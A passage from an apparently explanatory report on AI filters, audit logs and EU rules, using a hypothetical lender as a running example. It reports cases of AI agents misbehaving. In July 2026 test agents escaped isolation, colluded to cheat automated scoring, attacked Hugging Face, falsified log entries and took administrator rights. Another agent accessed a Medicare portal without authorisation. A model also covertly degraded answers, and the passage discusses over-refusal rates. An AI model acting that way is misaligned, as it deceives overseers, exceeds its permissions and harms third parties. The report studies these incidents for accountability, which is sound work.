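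Action filters check an AI agent's actions before it takes them. Parwani (2026), in *From Guardrails to Governance*, recommends checking which tool the agent is about to use, for which operation, whether the values are within approved limits, and whether the circumstances allow the action. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises developers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to deny anything outside the approved scope, pause doubtful steps for human approval, and "fail closed", meaning that the agent may not act while the check is unavailable. An agent at the lender might be allowed to read the credit register but not edit it, and to email only the applicant.

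Caps on spending or permissions are simpler still, because the software only has to count or consult a list. The lender's limit of 20,000 euros per loan works this way. OpenAI lets users of its coding agent, Codex, list the websites the agent may or may not visit in each project.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a system produces a million outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

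| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags are right, or about 9%. The filter makes few mistakes on harmless outputs, but there are so many harmless outputs that the mistakes outnumber the hits by more than ten to one. In general, if p is the share of outputs that are harmful, s the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags, then

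share of flags that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If one output in ten were harmful instead of one in a thousand, about 91% of the outputs the same filter flagged would be harmful. A vendor who quotes only "95% detection" therefore hasn't told the buyer how often the filter's flags will be correct.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A stricter threshold might cut false alarms to 0.1% of harmless outputs but catch only 80% of the harmful ones. The filter would then raise 999 false alarms, and 44% of its alarms would be correct, but it would miss 200 harmful outputs instead of 50. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, which is a policy judgment that cannot be derived from the detector's properties.

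The effect of a false alarm depends on what happens to flagged outputs. If an employee spends three minutes on each of the 10,940 flags, the work takes about 547 hours, most of it on outputs that were fine. If the software blocks the flagged outputs, no one has to review them, but 9,990 people lose an output they should have received.

### Published error rates and costs

Developers of large language models have published some figures for their own classifiers, though mostly without outside verification. Sharma and colleagues report that the version of their classifiers they considered practical to deploy raised refusals on Claude's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. According to Anthropic's blog post, the rise in refusals was not statistically significant in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. The rise amounts to only about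 19 extra refusals in that sample, so the true figure could be noticeably higher or lower.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a later version refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that it would add about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.0. At that refusal rate, a million harmless queries would lead to about 500 wrongful refusals, compared with about 3,800 at the earlier version's rate. The abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper behind the later version, gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on all production traffic, which is nearly the same measure if almost all traffic is harmless.

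Filtering in two stages saves compute. A detector that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a detector that uses more, so a false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal. According to United Nations University, the first stage flags about 5.5% of exchanges. It detects patterns in the model's internal activity, a technique that Anthropic says builds on its interpretability research. A filter can therefore depend on white-box access, even though its operators don't need to know why a certain pattern accompanies harmful text.

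A filter's overall error rate can be low even if it is wrong very often for some users. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a test at postgraduate level. A chemist would have been wrongly flagged far more often than the average user. Similarly, the lender's illness filter may hold up few letters overall, but many of those will be addressed to people who live on sickness benefit.

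Some false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company released Claude Fable 5 in June with almost all biology queries blocked. The classifier blocked a "safety margin" of questions that were very probably harmless, because Anthropic judged that helping someone build a biological weapon would be far worse than frustrating biologists. The alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which in its own tests cut biology-related fallbacks to a less capable model by about 85%. The update covered everyday health and educational questions, but professional work in fields such as virology still went to the less capable model.

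| Filter | Published figure | What the figure counts | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude classifiers, 2025 | 0.38 percentage points more refusals | Ordinary traffic | 23.7% |
| Later two-stage version | 0.05% refused | Harmless queries | About 1% |
| Fable 5 at launch, June 2026 | Fallback in under 5% | Sessions | Not given |
| Fable 5 biology update, August 2026 | About 85% fewer fallbacks | Biology-related fallbacks in tests | Not given |

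The launch figure is Anthropic's, as reported in Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. It isn't comparable with the figures for queries, because one session can contain many queries and the count includes justified fallbacks. Readers also can't calculate the level that remains after an 85% cut unless Anthropic publishes the starting number. None of the four figures estimates how many harmful outputs got past the filter in real use.

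### Telling people that a filter has acted

Fable 5 also had a filter that its users could not see. The model could deliberately weaken its answers to requests related to advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, without saying so. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had disclosed this in a paragraph of a 319-page safety document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers protested within hours. By the next day, the company had apologised and promised to make the filter visible, but warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers.

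At 0.03%, about 300 requests in a million would have been affected, but the main problem was that users would not have known when theirs were among them. A user who knows that a filter has blocked her can rephrase the request, go elsewhere or complain, while one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may rely on it. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests so that it can narrow its filters, but they can't report a false alarm they don't know about. People could learn from the published policy that such a filter existed, but not when it had weakened their own answers.

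Anthropic defended the hidden limits as a way to avoid helping those most willing to break its terms. A notice also helps people who want to evade a filter, and some of them succeed. This is a reason to keep the exact threshold secret, but a weak reason to let honest users believe they have received the model's best answer.

The current arrangement is more open. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, users see a notice when a flagged request falls back to another model, and the answer carries that model's name. The classifiers also examine files, search results and other material the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger a fallback. Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning get no fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes similar notices for that model. Customers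 pay for some refusals, including those triggered by the biology classifier, even if the model has produced nothing. Anthropic says it charges for these refusals to disrupt coordinated attacks and that the classifiers involved have its lowest false-positive rates, but customers flagged by mistake still pay.

OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers reroute suspicious cybersecurity requests to an older, weaker model, GPT-5.2. OpenAI had built a notice about the rerouting into a test version of one program and expected to add it to the others within days. Until then, some users could have received GPT-5.2's answer without an on-screen notice. The request logs did name the model, so developers who checked them could see which one had answered.

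Users are less certain to be notified when another company builds a product on the model. Automatic switching is off by default for businesses that connect their own software to Claude, and Anthropic tells these customers to set up the fallback themselves. If the lender used such a model to draft letters, its engineers would receive a reason for each blocked request, but the applicant would learn of the block only if somebody decided to tell her.

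### The postcode behind the letter

Now suppose the lender adds a term to its formula that subtracts 15 points from anyone who lives in a postcode where past borrowers often defaulted, and most people in those postcodes belong to the same ethnic minority. The applicant who scored exactly 410 on accurate data now scores 395, and the lender refuses her, though it would approve someone with identical finances who lives across the road in a postcode without the deduction.

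The lender also installs a filter that blocks any refusal letter mentioning ethnicity. Her letter gives a score below 410 as the only reason, so it passes, as do the letters to her neighbours. She was refused the loan because of her postcode, even though the filter worked as intended.

A better detector would not solve this, because the unfairness becomes visible only when someone compares refusals across groups of applicants with similar finances, and a filter that examines one output at a time never makes that comparison. The filter could make the problem harder to find. If a language model drafted the letters and one draft included an explicit statement that the applicant's background had counted against her, the filter would block it. Unless somebody then investigated, a clerk would rewrite the letter, the refusal would stand, and the lender would have removed the best evidence of what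 went wrong.

Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, make a similar point about legal risk. An AI system can discriminate, or give plausible but wrong financial advice, without using a banned word. All three work for Luminos.AI, a vendor with a commercial interest in persuading companies that filters are insufficient, but the postcode example doesn't depend on their credibility. They suggest that governance teams ask which risks the filters don't cover, how consistently they work, what evidence supports them, and what happens when they fail.

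### Four questions a filter leaves open

Someone has to decide what counts as harmful and how many false alarms to accept. Anthropic wrote the rules for Fable 5's biology filter, consulted experts inside and outside the company when it revised them, and decided when to relax them. A company may also have an interest in where it sets the limits. A more accurate classifier would not address the objection Goldman quotes from Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who said that Anthropic was using its best model for advanced AI research while hindering others who tried to do the same.

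When a filter blocks a request, the person affected needs to know which rule it applied and what in the request matched that rule. She may not be able to guess if the filter reacted to a file or a search result. A score of 0.83 against a threshold of 0.70 explains why the software acted, but not whether it should have.

False alarms can produce complaints, but misses usually leave no trace in the filter's records. In the example of a million outputs, the filter let through 989,060, of which 50 were harmful, or about one in 20,000. The lender would learn nothing about those 50 by examining every flag. An employee who checked a random 10,000 of the outputs that passed would probably find one harmful output or none.

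**Who can appeal, and to whom?** OpenAI may suspend access for up to seven days when activity passes its thresholds for suspicious cybersecurity work, and customers who think this is a mistake can contact support. If a business hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier, one user's activity may cause all of them to lose access. OpenAI and Anthropic also let security professionals apply for verified access with fewer restrictions. This may help a legitimate researcher more than an appeal would, but it doesn't establish whether the original block was right.

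### Governance around a filter

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms and other services that host users' content, regulates the decisions such filters produce. If a platform removes a post or makes a product listing harder to find, it must send the user a statement of reasons. The European Commission requires these statements to be clear and specific, and to cite the law or term of service that the platform applied. Platforms must also submit them to a public database, which the Commission has run since 25 September 2023. Anyone can download anonymised copies from it.

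On 2 September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 active platforms over 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Software alone made 43% of the decisions. These totals cover far more than disputed speech. Maynard notes in *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons* that a few marketplaces dominate them, and that Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings in a month. The automated share could therefore be very different for political posts, for example.

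A statement also does not always give much of a reason. The most frequently reported violation in the database is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". This category shows what kind of authority the platform relied on, but on its own it gives the user little to dispute. The rest of the statement has to provide the specific term and the facts.

Platforms also publish periodic reports with totals of their moderation decisions. The European Commission has introduced a common format for these reports, with the same content categories as the database. Researchers can now check the totals a platform reports against the individual statements it has filed, without access to its filter.

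Users can complain to the platform and, if that fails, go to an independent dispute body or a court. Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* reports a Commission finding from February 2026 that the Digital Services Act had led to the reversal of nearly 50 million moderation decisions in two years. That is a small fraction of all decisions, but it is not an error rate, because most people never complain. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, independent dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they resolved. People presumably take their stronger cases to these bodies, so 52% is not an estimate for moderation in general either. Still, the figures show that when decisions are reviewed, reviewers often find that the platform was wrong.

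The act also requires the largest platforms to pay for independent yearly audits and to give researchers access to certain data. Both help with errors that complaints don't reveal. Platforms file statements only about content they restrict, so illegal material that a filter misses doesn't appear in the database unless someone reports it and the platform then acts.

The DSA adds an identifiable rule, a reason for each decision, a way to contest it and outside scrutiny of the whole system. The same filter could operate without these safeguards, and none of them requires the platform to explain how its classifier works internally. Their effect also depends on how well platforms comply. A platform could meet the formal requirements with vague statements of reasons and a complaints process in which nobody reads the complaints properly, and still correct few decisions.

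### Upload filters in court

Some filters screen content before anyone can see it. In 2019 the EU adopted a copyright directive that makes platforms directly liable when users upload protected works without permission. Platforms can avoid liability if, among other things, they try to prevent the upload of works that rightholders have identified. Poland asked for this duty to be annulled, arguing that it violated freedom of expression.

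In *Judgment in Case C-401/19 Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed with Poland that platforms with many uploads have to use automatic filters to meet their duty under the directive, and that this limits users' freedom of expression. But it dismissed the case because it found the directive's safeguards sufficient. The directive rules out measures that block lawful uploads, protects uses such as parody, and obliges platforms to tell users about these exceptions. Rightholders have to supply the relevant information first, and platforms don't have to monitor everything or investigate whether an upload is lawful. If a platform still blocks a lawful upload, the user must have a way to challenge the decision.

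The Court also held that a filter which "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content" would be incompatible with freedom of expression. One reason is that the file alone may not show whether the content is lawful. The Court points out, in a passage available in IPPT's *CJEU* (2022), that exceptions to copyright differ between member states and that some works are out of copyright in some of them. A detector can match a song perfectly without establishing whether the uploader had a right to use it.

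The judgment is clearer about the need for safeguards around a filter than about how accurate the filter must be. The Court did not define "adequately" by setting a maximum false-alarm rate, and any filter with a rate above zero will block some lawful uploads if it handles enough of them. Communia, an advocacy group, notes that the Court also gave no criteria for recognising uploads that platforms must presume lawful, although its Advocate General had proposed some.

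### Where a constraint is enough

A constraint can work well without anyone understanding the system it constrains. Stock exchanges, for example, use circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices fall too far. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index normally stops trading for 15 minutes. The pause gives people time to find out whether bad news, a panic or faulty trading software caused the fall.

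Spending caps have the same advantage. The lender receives about 400 applications per working day. If a fault made its agent approve all of them at the maximum of 20,000 euros, the company would lend 8 million euros before anyone came to work the next morning. A daily limit of 4 million would halve that, whatever the cause. The limit on each loan would not be enough by itself, because it doesn't restrict the number of loans.

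These constraints work because a simple measurement reveals the danger and the limit caps the damage. Stopping also has to be fairly harmless. A lender can pause new loans for a day, but a welfare agency that suspended all payments whenever a number looked odd would hurt the people it was trying to protect.

The lender can catch some failures with little more than a counter. It normally refuses about 120 people a day, so it could stop the letters whenever refusals pass 200. This would catch a register failure that doubled refusals to 240. But on an ordinary day about seven of the 120 refusals rest on faulty data, and the letters to those seven people look exactly like the rest.

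| Harm at the lender | Where a fixed limit could catch it | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| An agent lends too much in a day | The running total | Set the limit and decide who may lift it |
| Refusals double because the register fails | The day's count of refusals | Find the fault and reopen any refusals already sent |
| A letter reveals an illness | The text of the letter | Rewrite it, and check some of the letters that passed |
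| A refusal rests on a loan the applicant has repaid | Nowhere in the output | Compare the data with their source |
| The postcode stands in for ethnicity | Nowhere in any single output | Compare refusals between groups and change the formula |

The first two limits mostly protect the lender's money and operations. The last two harms fall on applicants, and the lender may not notice them because it loses only a potential customer when it refuses someone without justification. The lender could add any number of filters without removing either harm. To find these harms, someone has to know which data and which version of the formula produced each refusal.

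## The record that lets a decision be reconstructed

A simple test of such a record is whether someone unfamiliar with the case, such as an auditor, a judge or a new employee, can use it two years later to establish what the lender decided, which data, system version and rule were used, and who could have changed the outcome. The people involved may have left or forgotten the case, so the reader has to rely on the record and on outside evidence to compare with it.

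Suppose the lender refused the applicant with the repaid loan on 3 March 2026. A record that passes the test might look like this.

| What the stranger asks | What the record has to contain | The refusal of 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| What did the lender decide? | Case number, outcome, time it took effect | Case 18204, refused, letter sent at 18:00 |
| On which data? | Each value, its source and date, and a copy of the source | Income 40 (January payslip); debt ratio 40% (register extract of 28 February); 4 years in job (application form) |
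| With which version? | Exact version of the formula or model, its instructions and the software | Formula version 7, in use since 20 January |
| Under which rule? | The criterion, who set it and when | Approve at 410 or above; the head of credit set this on 15 January |
| How did the output come about? | Intermediate steps and result | 400 + 80 − 120 + 20 = 380 |
| Who could have changed it? | Names, powers, the time they had and what they did | The credit officer on duty (name in the file) could hold the letter from 15:10 to 18:00 and did not open the case |
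| What happened afterwards? | Later corrections, added without deleting anything | The applicant sent proof of repayment on 11 March; nobody has reopened the case |

In March 2028 the stranger can redo the sum and see where each figure came from. If the bank confirms that the applicant had already repaid the loan, the stranger has found the mistake.

The field on who could have intervened is easy to fill in with too little detail. Companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. IAPP wants them to record the named reviewer, her authority, what should trigger an intervention, and whom she can escalate a case to. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue for at least three layers of oversight: staff who can stop single outputs,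 staff who watch the system over weeks and redesign it, and staff who enforce laws and contracts. At the lender these might be the credit officer, the head of credit and a compliance officer. A full record names all of them, because the credit officer may have had no time to stop a refusal that the head of credit could have prevented by redesigning the system in January.

### How reconstruction fails

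Often someone has overwritten the data. Suppose the register's staff delete the repaid loan in April, and the lender has kept only a link to the applicant's entry. The stranger follows the link, finds a debt ratio of 30%, computes 410 and can't see why the lender refused, because the correction erased the evidence of the mistake. The lender can prevent this by adding new facts instead of replacing old ones, and by recording both the date each fact became true and the date the lender learned of it.

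If a lender rents a language model, the provider may replace it with a newer version under the same name, or a manager may reword the instructions without telling anyone. The record therefore needs the exact model version, the full instructions, any documents the software retrieved, and the settings. Even with that record, someone reconstructing the decision may be unable to run the old model if the provider has withdrawn it.

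Rerunning a language model may give a different result anyway. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose "approve" has a probability of 60% for one application and "refuse" 40%. Two runs on the same file then agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If the lender refused the application and the stranger's single rerun produces "approve", she learns very little about what happened in March, so the lender has to store the original output. Repeated reruns are still useful, because about eight refusals in twenty would suggest that the decision was close to a coin toss, and the applicant could reasonably object to that.

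Switching off the random choice does not guarantee that a model will give the same answer each time. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported that they sent a model the same request 1,000 times this way and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because of small rounding differences that depended on how many other requests the server was handling. After they rewrote parts of the software, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software ran more slowly.

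Decisions are even harder to reconstruct when they are spread over several agents. One agent might choose the register, another summarise the payslips and a third recommend a refusal, each with its own log, clock and case number. To link these logs, the lender needs every agent to use the same case number and to record, at each step, which earlier outputs it relied on. Small gaps in the records also add up. If a case takes ten steps and each step's record has an independent 1% chance of being lost, only about 90% of cases (0.99¹⁰) have a complete record. Out of 30,000 refusals, roughly 2,900 would have incomplete records.

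Another common reason records are missing is developers' attitude to documentation. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers tend to regard it as time-consuming, optional and unnecessary, partly because they work on several fast-moving projects at once.

### Hash chains

Even with a complete record, the lender has to convince outsiders that nobody has edited it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, and the same file always gives the same number. In a hash chain, each record's number also depends on the previous record's number.

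A toy version starts with 0. For each case, it multiplies the previous number by 31, adds the new score, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder.

| Case | Score | Chain number | Chain number if someone changes the first score to 410 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 380 | 380 | 410 |
| 2 | 410 | 226 | 159 |
| 3 | 395 | 422 | 339 |

Suppose the lender sends the last number, 422, to its regulator every evening. If an employee later changes the first score to hide a refusal, anyone who recomputes the chain gets 339 instead of 422 and knows that someone has altered the record. But the toy function is easy to cheat, because the employee could also change the third score to 478, which brings the last number back to 422. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces a number of 256 binary digits, and nobody has yet found two files that give the same number.

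Someone other than the lender has to hold the number. If only the lender holds the chain, it can change a record and recompute everything after it, and the new chain will look as valid as the old one.

### Commitments

A hash can also fix a rule in advance. Kroll, Huey, Barocas and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, want organisations to be able to prove what they call procedural regularity, roughly that an organisation applied the same rule to everyone and did not adjust it for particular people. Their main tool is the cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of putting a document in a sealed envelope and handing it over. The lender could use commitments as follows:

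1. Before it considers any applications, it writes down its rule and adds a long random number, which it keeps secret.
2. It computes the hash of the rule and the random number together and publishes the result. It can no longer change the rule unnoticed, because a different rule would give a different hash.
3. It makes a similar commitment to each applicant's data.
4. With each decision it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives this decision.
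5. If a court orders it to, it reveals the rule and the random number, and anyone can recompute the hash.

Without the random number, a competitor who knew the general form of the formula could find the threshold by hashing a version with every value from 300 to 500 and seeing which one matched. Including the number lets the lender keep its formula confidential and still prove that it used the same formula to decide all 100,000 applications.

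The proof does not show that the rule is good or that the data is accurate. If the lender commits to a formula that takes 15 points off in certain postcodes, the proof shows only that it took 15 points off everyone who lived there. The refused applicant could open the commitment to her own data and check that the lender used a debt ratio of 40%, but that ratio would still be wrong. An intact chain can also leave cases out. If the lender gave every applicant a receipt for her entry, a missing entry would come to light when she complained.

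### When courts presume that the computer is right

A record can also be false from the start, and in the British Post Office scandal the courts largely left it to defendants to show this. The Post Office introduced accounting software called Horizon in its branches from 1999. When Horizon displayed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster, who ran the branch as an independent business, and often prosecuted them. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon evidence.

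Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, criticised it as burdensome.

Sub-postmasters therefore needed evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, held most of it. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, and the Post Office resisted disclosing it even when hundreds of sub-postmasters sued. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that Fujitsu staff could alter those accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. A truthful account of who could change the records would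 have undermined many prosecutions, because they assumed that only the branch could have caused the loss. In 2024 Parliament quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by statute.

The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on the presumption in January 2025, more than five years after the judgment. The case for changing the presumption is strong because it puts the burden on the person with the least access to the records. Going back to the old rule would have drawbacks, because most documents in a modern trial have passed through a computer. A narrower reform could require anyone who relies on a system's output to disclose its error log, its version history and a list of the people who can edit its data.

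### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires organisations to create records before anything has gone wrong. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and monitoring its operation while deployers use it.

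The Act lists minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for credit scoring. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* confirms that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, and links the logging duty to practices such as giving every dataset and every model-building run a unique identifier. Without a list of required fields, a provider might argue that timestamps and error codes are enough, and an authority that disagreed would have to argue from the purposes of the logs.

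The two-year test depends partly on how long the logs are kept. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with their other regulatory documentation, so a bank may have to keep them longer. The deployer's duty covers only logs under its control. If a lender rents its model, the provider may hold part of the log, and the lender would need a contract that gives it a copy.

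Technical documentation lasts much longer. Under the European Commission's *Article 11*, a provider has to write it before the system goes into use and keep it up to date, although the 2026 amendment lets small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, use a simplified form. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents, which include:

- the version and how it relates to earlier versions
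- the general logic, the main design choices and what the system optimises for
- where the training data came from and how the provider selected them
- test logs and reports, with dates and the signatures of those responsible
- accuracy for particular groups of people
- relevant changes over the system's lifetime

Providers must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but the list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* doesn't include the logs. A stranger in March 2028 might therefore find a full description of formula version 7 and its test results, but no record of the debt ratio of 40%. If the lender kept its logs for only the minimum six months, it could have deleted them in September 2026. A period "appropriate to the intended purpose" should arguably last at least as long as an applicant can sue over a refusal, but the article doesn't specify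 this.

Technical standards could eventually supply the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on AI system logging from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, was still a draft in 2025. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, planned to adopt it too. Once the Commission has published a harmonised standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Annex IV requires a provider that has not applied such a standard to describe its own solution in detail.

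### A lawful log that cannot support a finding

Even a log that meets the legal duty may be of little use in a dispute. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) considers yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether a person could have intervened. A record is enough to answer such a question only if some procedure applied to it reliably produces the true answer.

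Suppose the lender's log has the entry "letter queued 15:10, sent 18:00, permitted" on both Monday and Tuesday. On Monday, an officer with the power to hold letters was at her desk all afternoon. On Tuesday, she was on leave and nobody replaced her. A person could have intervened on Monday but not on Tuesday, and nobody can tell this from the log, even if it is well protected against tampering.

In Janssen's view the record needs two things that a bare list of actions lacks. It has to connect events to the legal category that matters, for example by marking a document as health data. It also has to contain the relation on which the answer depends, such as which output came from which source, or whether someone's authority was valid at the time. He applies this to four questions, which would look like this at the lender:

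| Question | What a bare log contains | What the lender has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the company? | An agent sent a file | The kind of data in the file, and whether the recipient was outside the company |
| Could a person have intervened? | The letter went out at 18:00 | Who had the power to hold it, and for how long |
| Did a barrier between two sets of information hold? | One agent read a hardship file; another recommended a refusal | Whether anything from the file reached the second agent |
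| Was delegated authority valid when an agent used it? | The agent approved a loan | Who gave it that authority, within what limits, and whether anyone had withdrawn it |

Agents make this harder, as the barrier question shows. One agent may have permission to read letters about illness and another to recommend refusals. Checking each action separately reveals no violation, because each agent did only what the lender allowed. Any violation would be in the information passed between them.

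Janssen accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the duty in Article 12, and he doesn't say the Act requires any particular format. His legal argument rests more on Article 14, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If a company's record doesn't show whether anyone could have intervened, the company can't use it as evidence that oversight was possible. He also admits that a record with all the right fields may be incomplete or dishonest, and that his criterion leaves out fairness and discrimination, which are patterns across many decisions.

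The criterion is useful because a lender can write down the questions a court might ask and check whether its log contains the answers. A court can also look beyond the log, for instance at the staff rota for Tuesday, but after two years that rota may no longer exist. One could object that the criterion is obvious, since nobody can read from a log what isn't in it, and Janssen concedes that it may be trivial if companies already keep suitable records. He has planned an experiment in which three expert panels judge the same cases, one from bare logs, one from logs that also show where information came from, and one from logs with the legal categories as well. He has not yet reported results.

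### What outsiders learned about OpenAI's agents

A case from July 2026 shows how much investigators can learn from records that nobody designed for investigations. OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. Around 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to spend six days on its premises. Two were from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one was from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the gaps in their evidence.

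OpenAI gave the researchers more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The researchers traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, which let them reconstruct the sequence of events, which agents had assigned work to others, and how a joint effort to cheat on the tests turned into the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked. This conclusion rests partly on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they actually reached their decisions.

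They also checked whether the record was complete by drawing 100 messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the action behind each one. From this sample, they estimated that agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board, although gaps in the transcripts reduced the visible share to a bit over 90%. An auditor could test the lender in the same way, by collecting 100 refusal letters from applicants and looking for each one in the log.

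The gaps correspond closely to the fields in the lender's record:

- **Time.** The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The researchers had to estimate these, and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
- **Integrity.** Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, as far as the researchers could tell only in small experiments. Agents had also gained administrator rights on relevant systems by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the messages. METR considered later tampering with the messages unlikely but could not rule it out.
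- **Version.** The researchers couldn't run the main model again, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident.
- **Selection.** OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added a much broader set, and the researchers substantially expanded and revised their report.

Hashes deposited with an outsider every hour would have shown whether anyone had changed the messages afterwards, but not whether an entry was false when an agent wrote it. To check that, investigators need a second record that the agent can't influence, such as a separate system's log of the commands it receives.

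The amount of material was also a problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the researchers delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which produced over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and METR could not rule out that they had misled the researchers. For an outsider with a smaller budget, reading it two years later, a record this large would be about as hard to use as an incomplete one.

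METR had asked for more systematic records before this report appeared. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents routinely and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers.

### From June to September in Australia

A record of what an automated system did is useful only if someone reviews it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament by the government. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team reviewed past agent runs and had documented the incident by 12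 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that operates Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff saw the email about 36 hours later and took the portal offline on 15 September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information.

The portal's operator does not seem to have noticed anything in the meantime. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the access "might not have been discovered" if the company hadn't sent the email. Services Australia later went through its own logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI described. This check is valuable because the two organisations kept separate records, but it began only after someone told the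 agency where to look.

Searching old records is also expensive. OpenAI says it is spending more than 500,000 US dollars a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of data, going back to November 2025, for similar incidents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). If OpenAI had kept its logs for only six months, the general minimum in the AI Act, it could not have searched that far back when it discovered the Medicare incident.

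OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the access in its records, and at least 29 more to tell the agency. Better monitoring might have shortened the first delay. Kwon said the second occurred because the company wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. He told the hearing that it should have informed them much sooner, even with partial information.

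## What affected people must be told

A record helps a refused applicant only if she knows it exists. Suppose the lender refuses a second applicant, who earns 34,000 euros, spends 38% of it on debts and has held her job for eight years. She scores 400 + 68 − 114 + 40 = 394, 16 points too few. To respond to the refusal, she first has to learn that a formula scored her. Then she needs the reasons, in a form that lets her check the facts or change her circumstances. Separate laws cover these steps, and a company can comply with the law on one step and still leave her unable to take the next.

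### Finding out that software was involved

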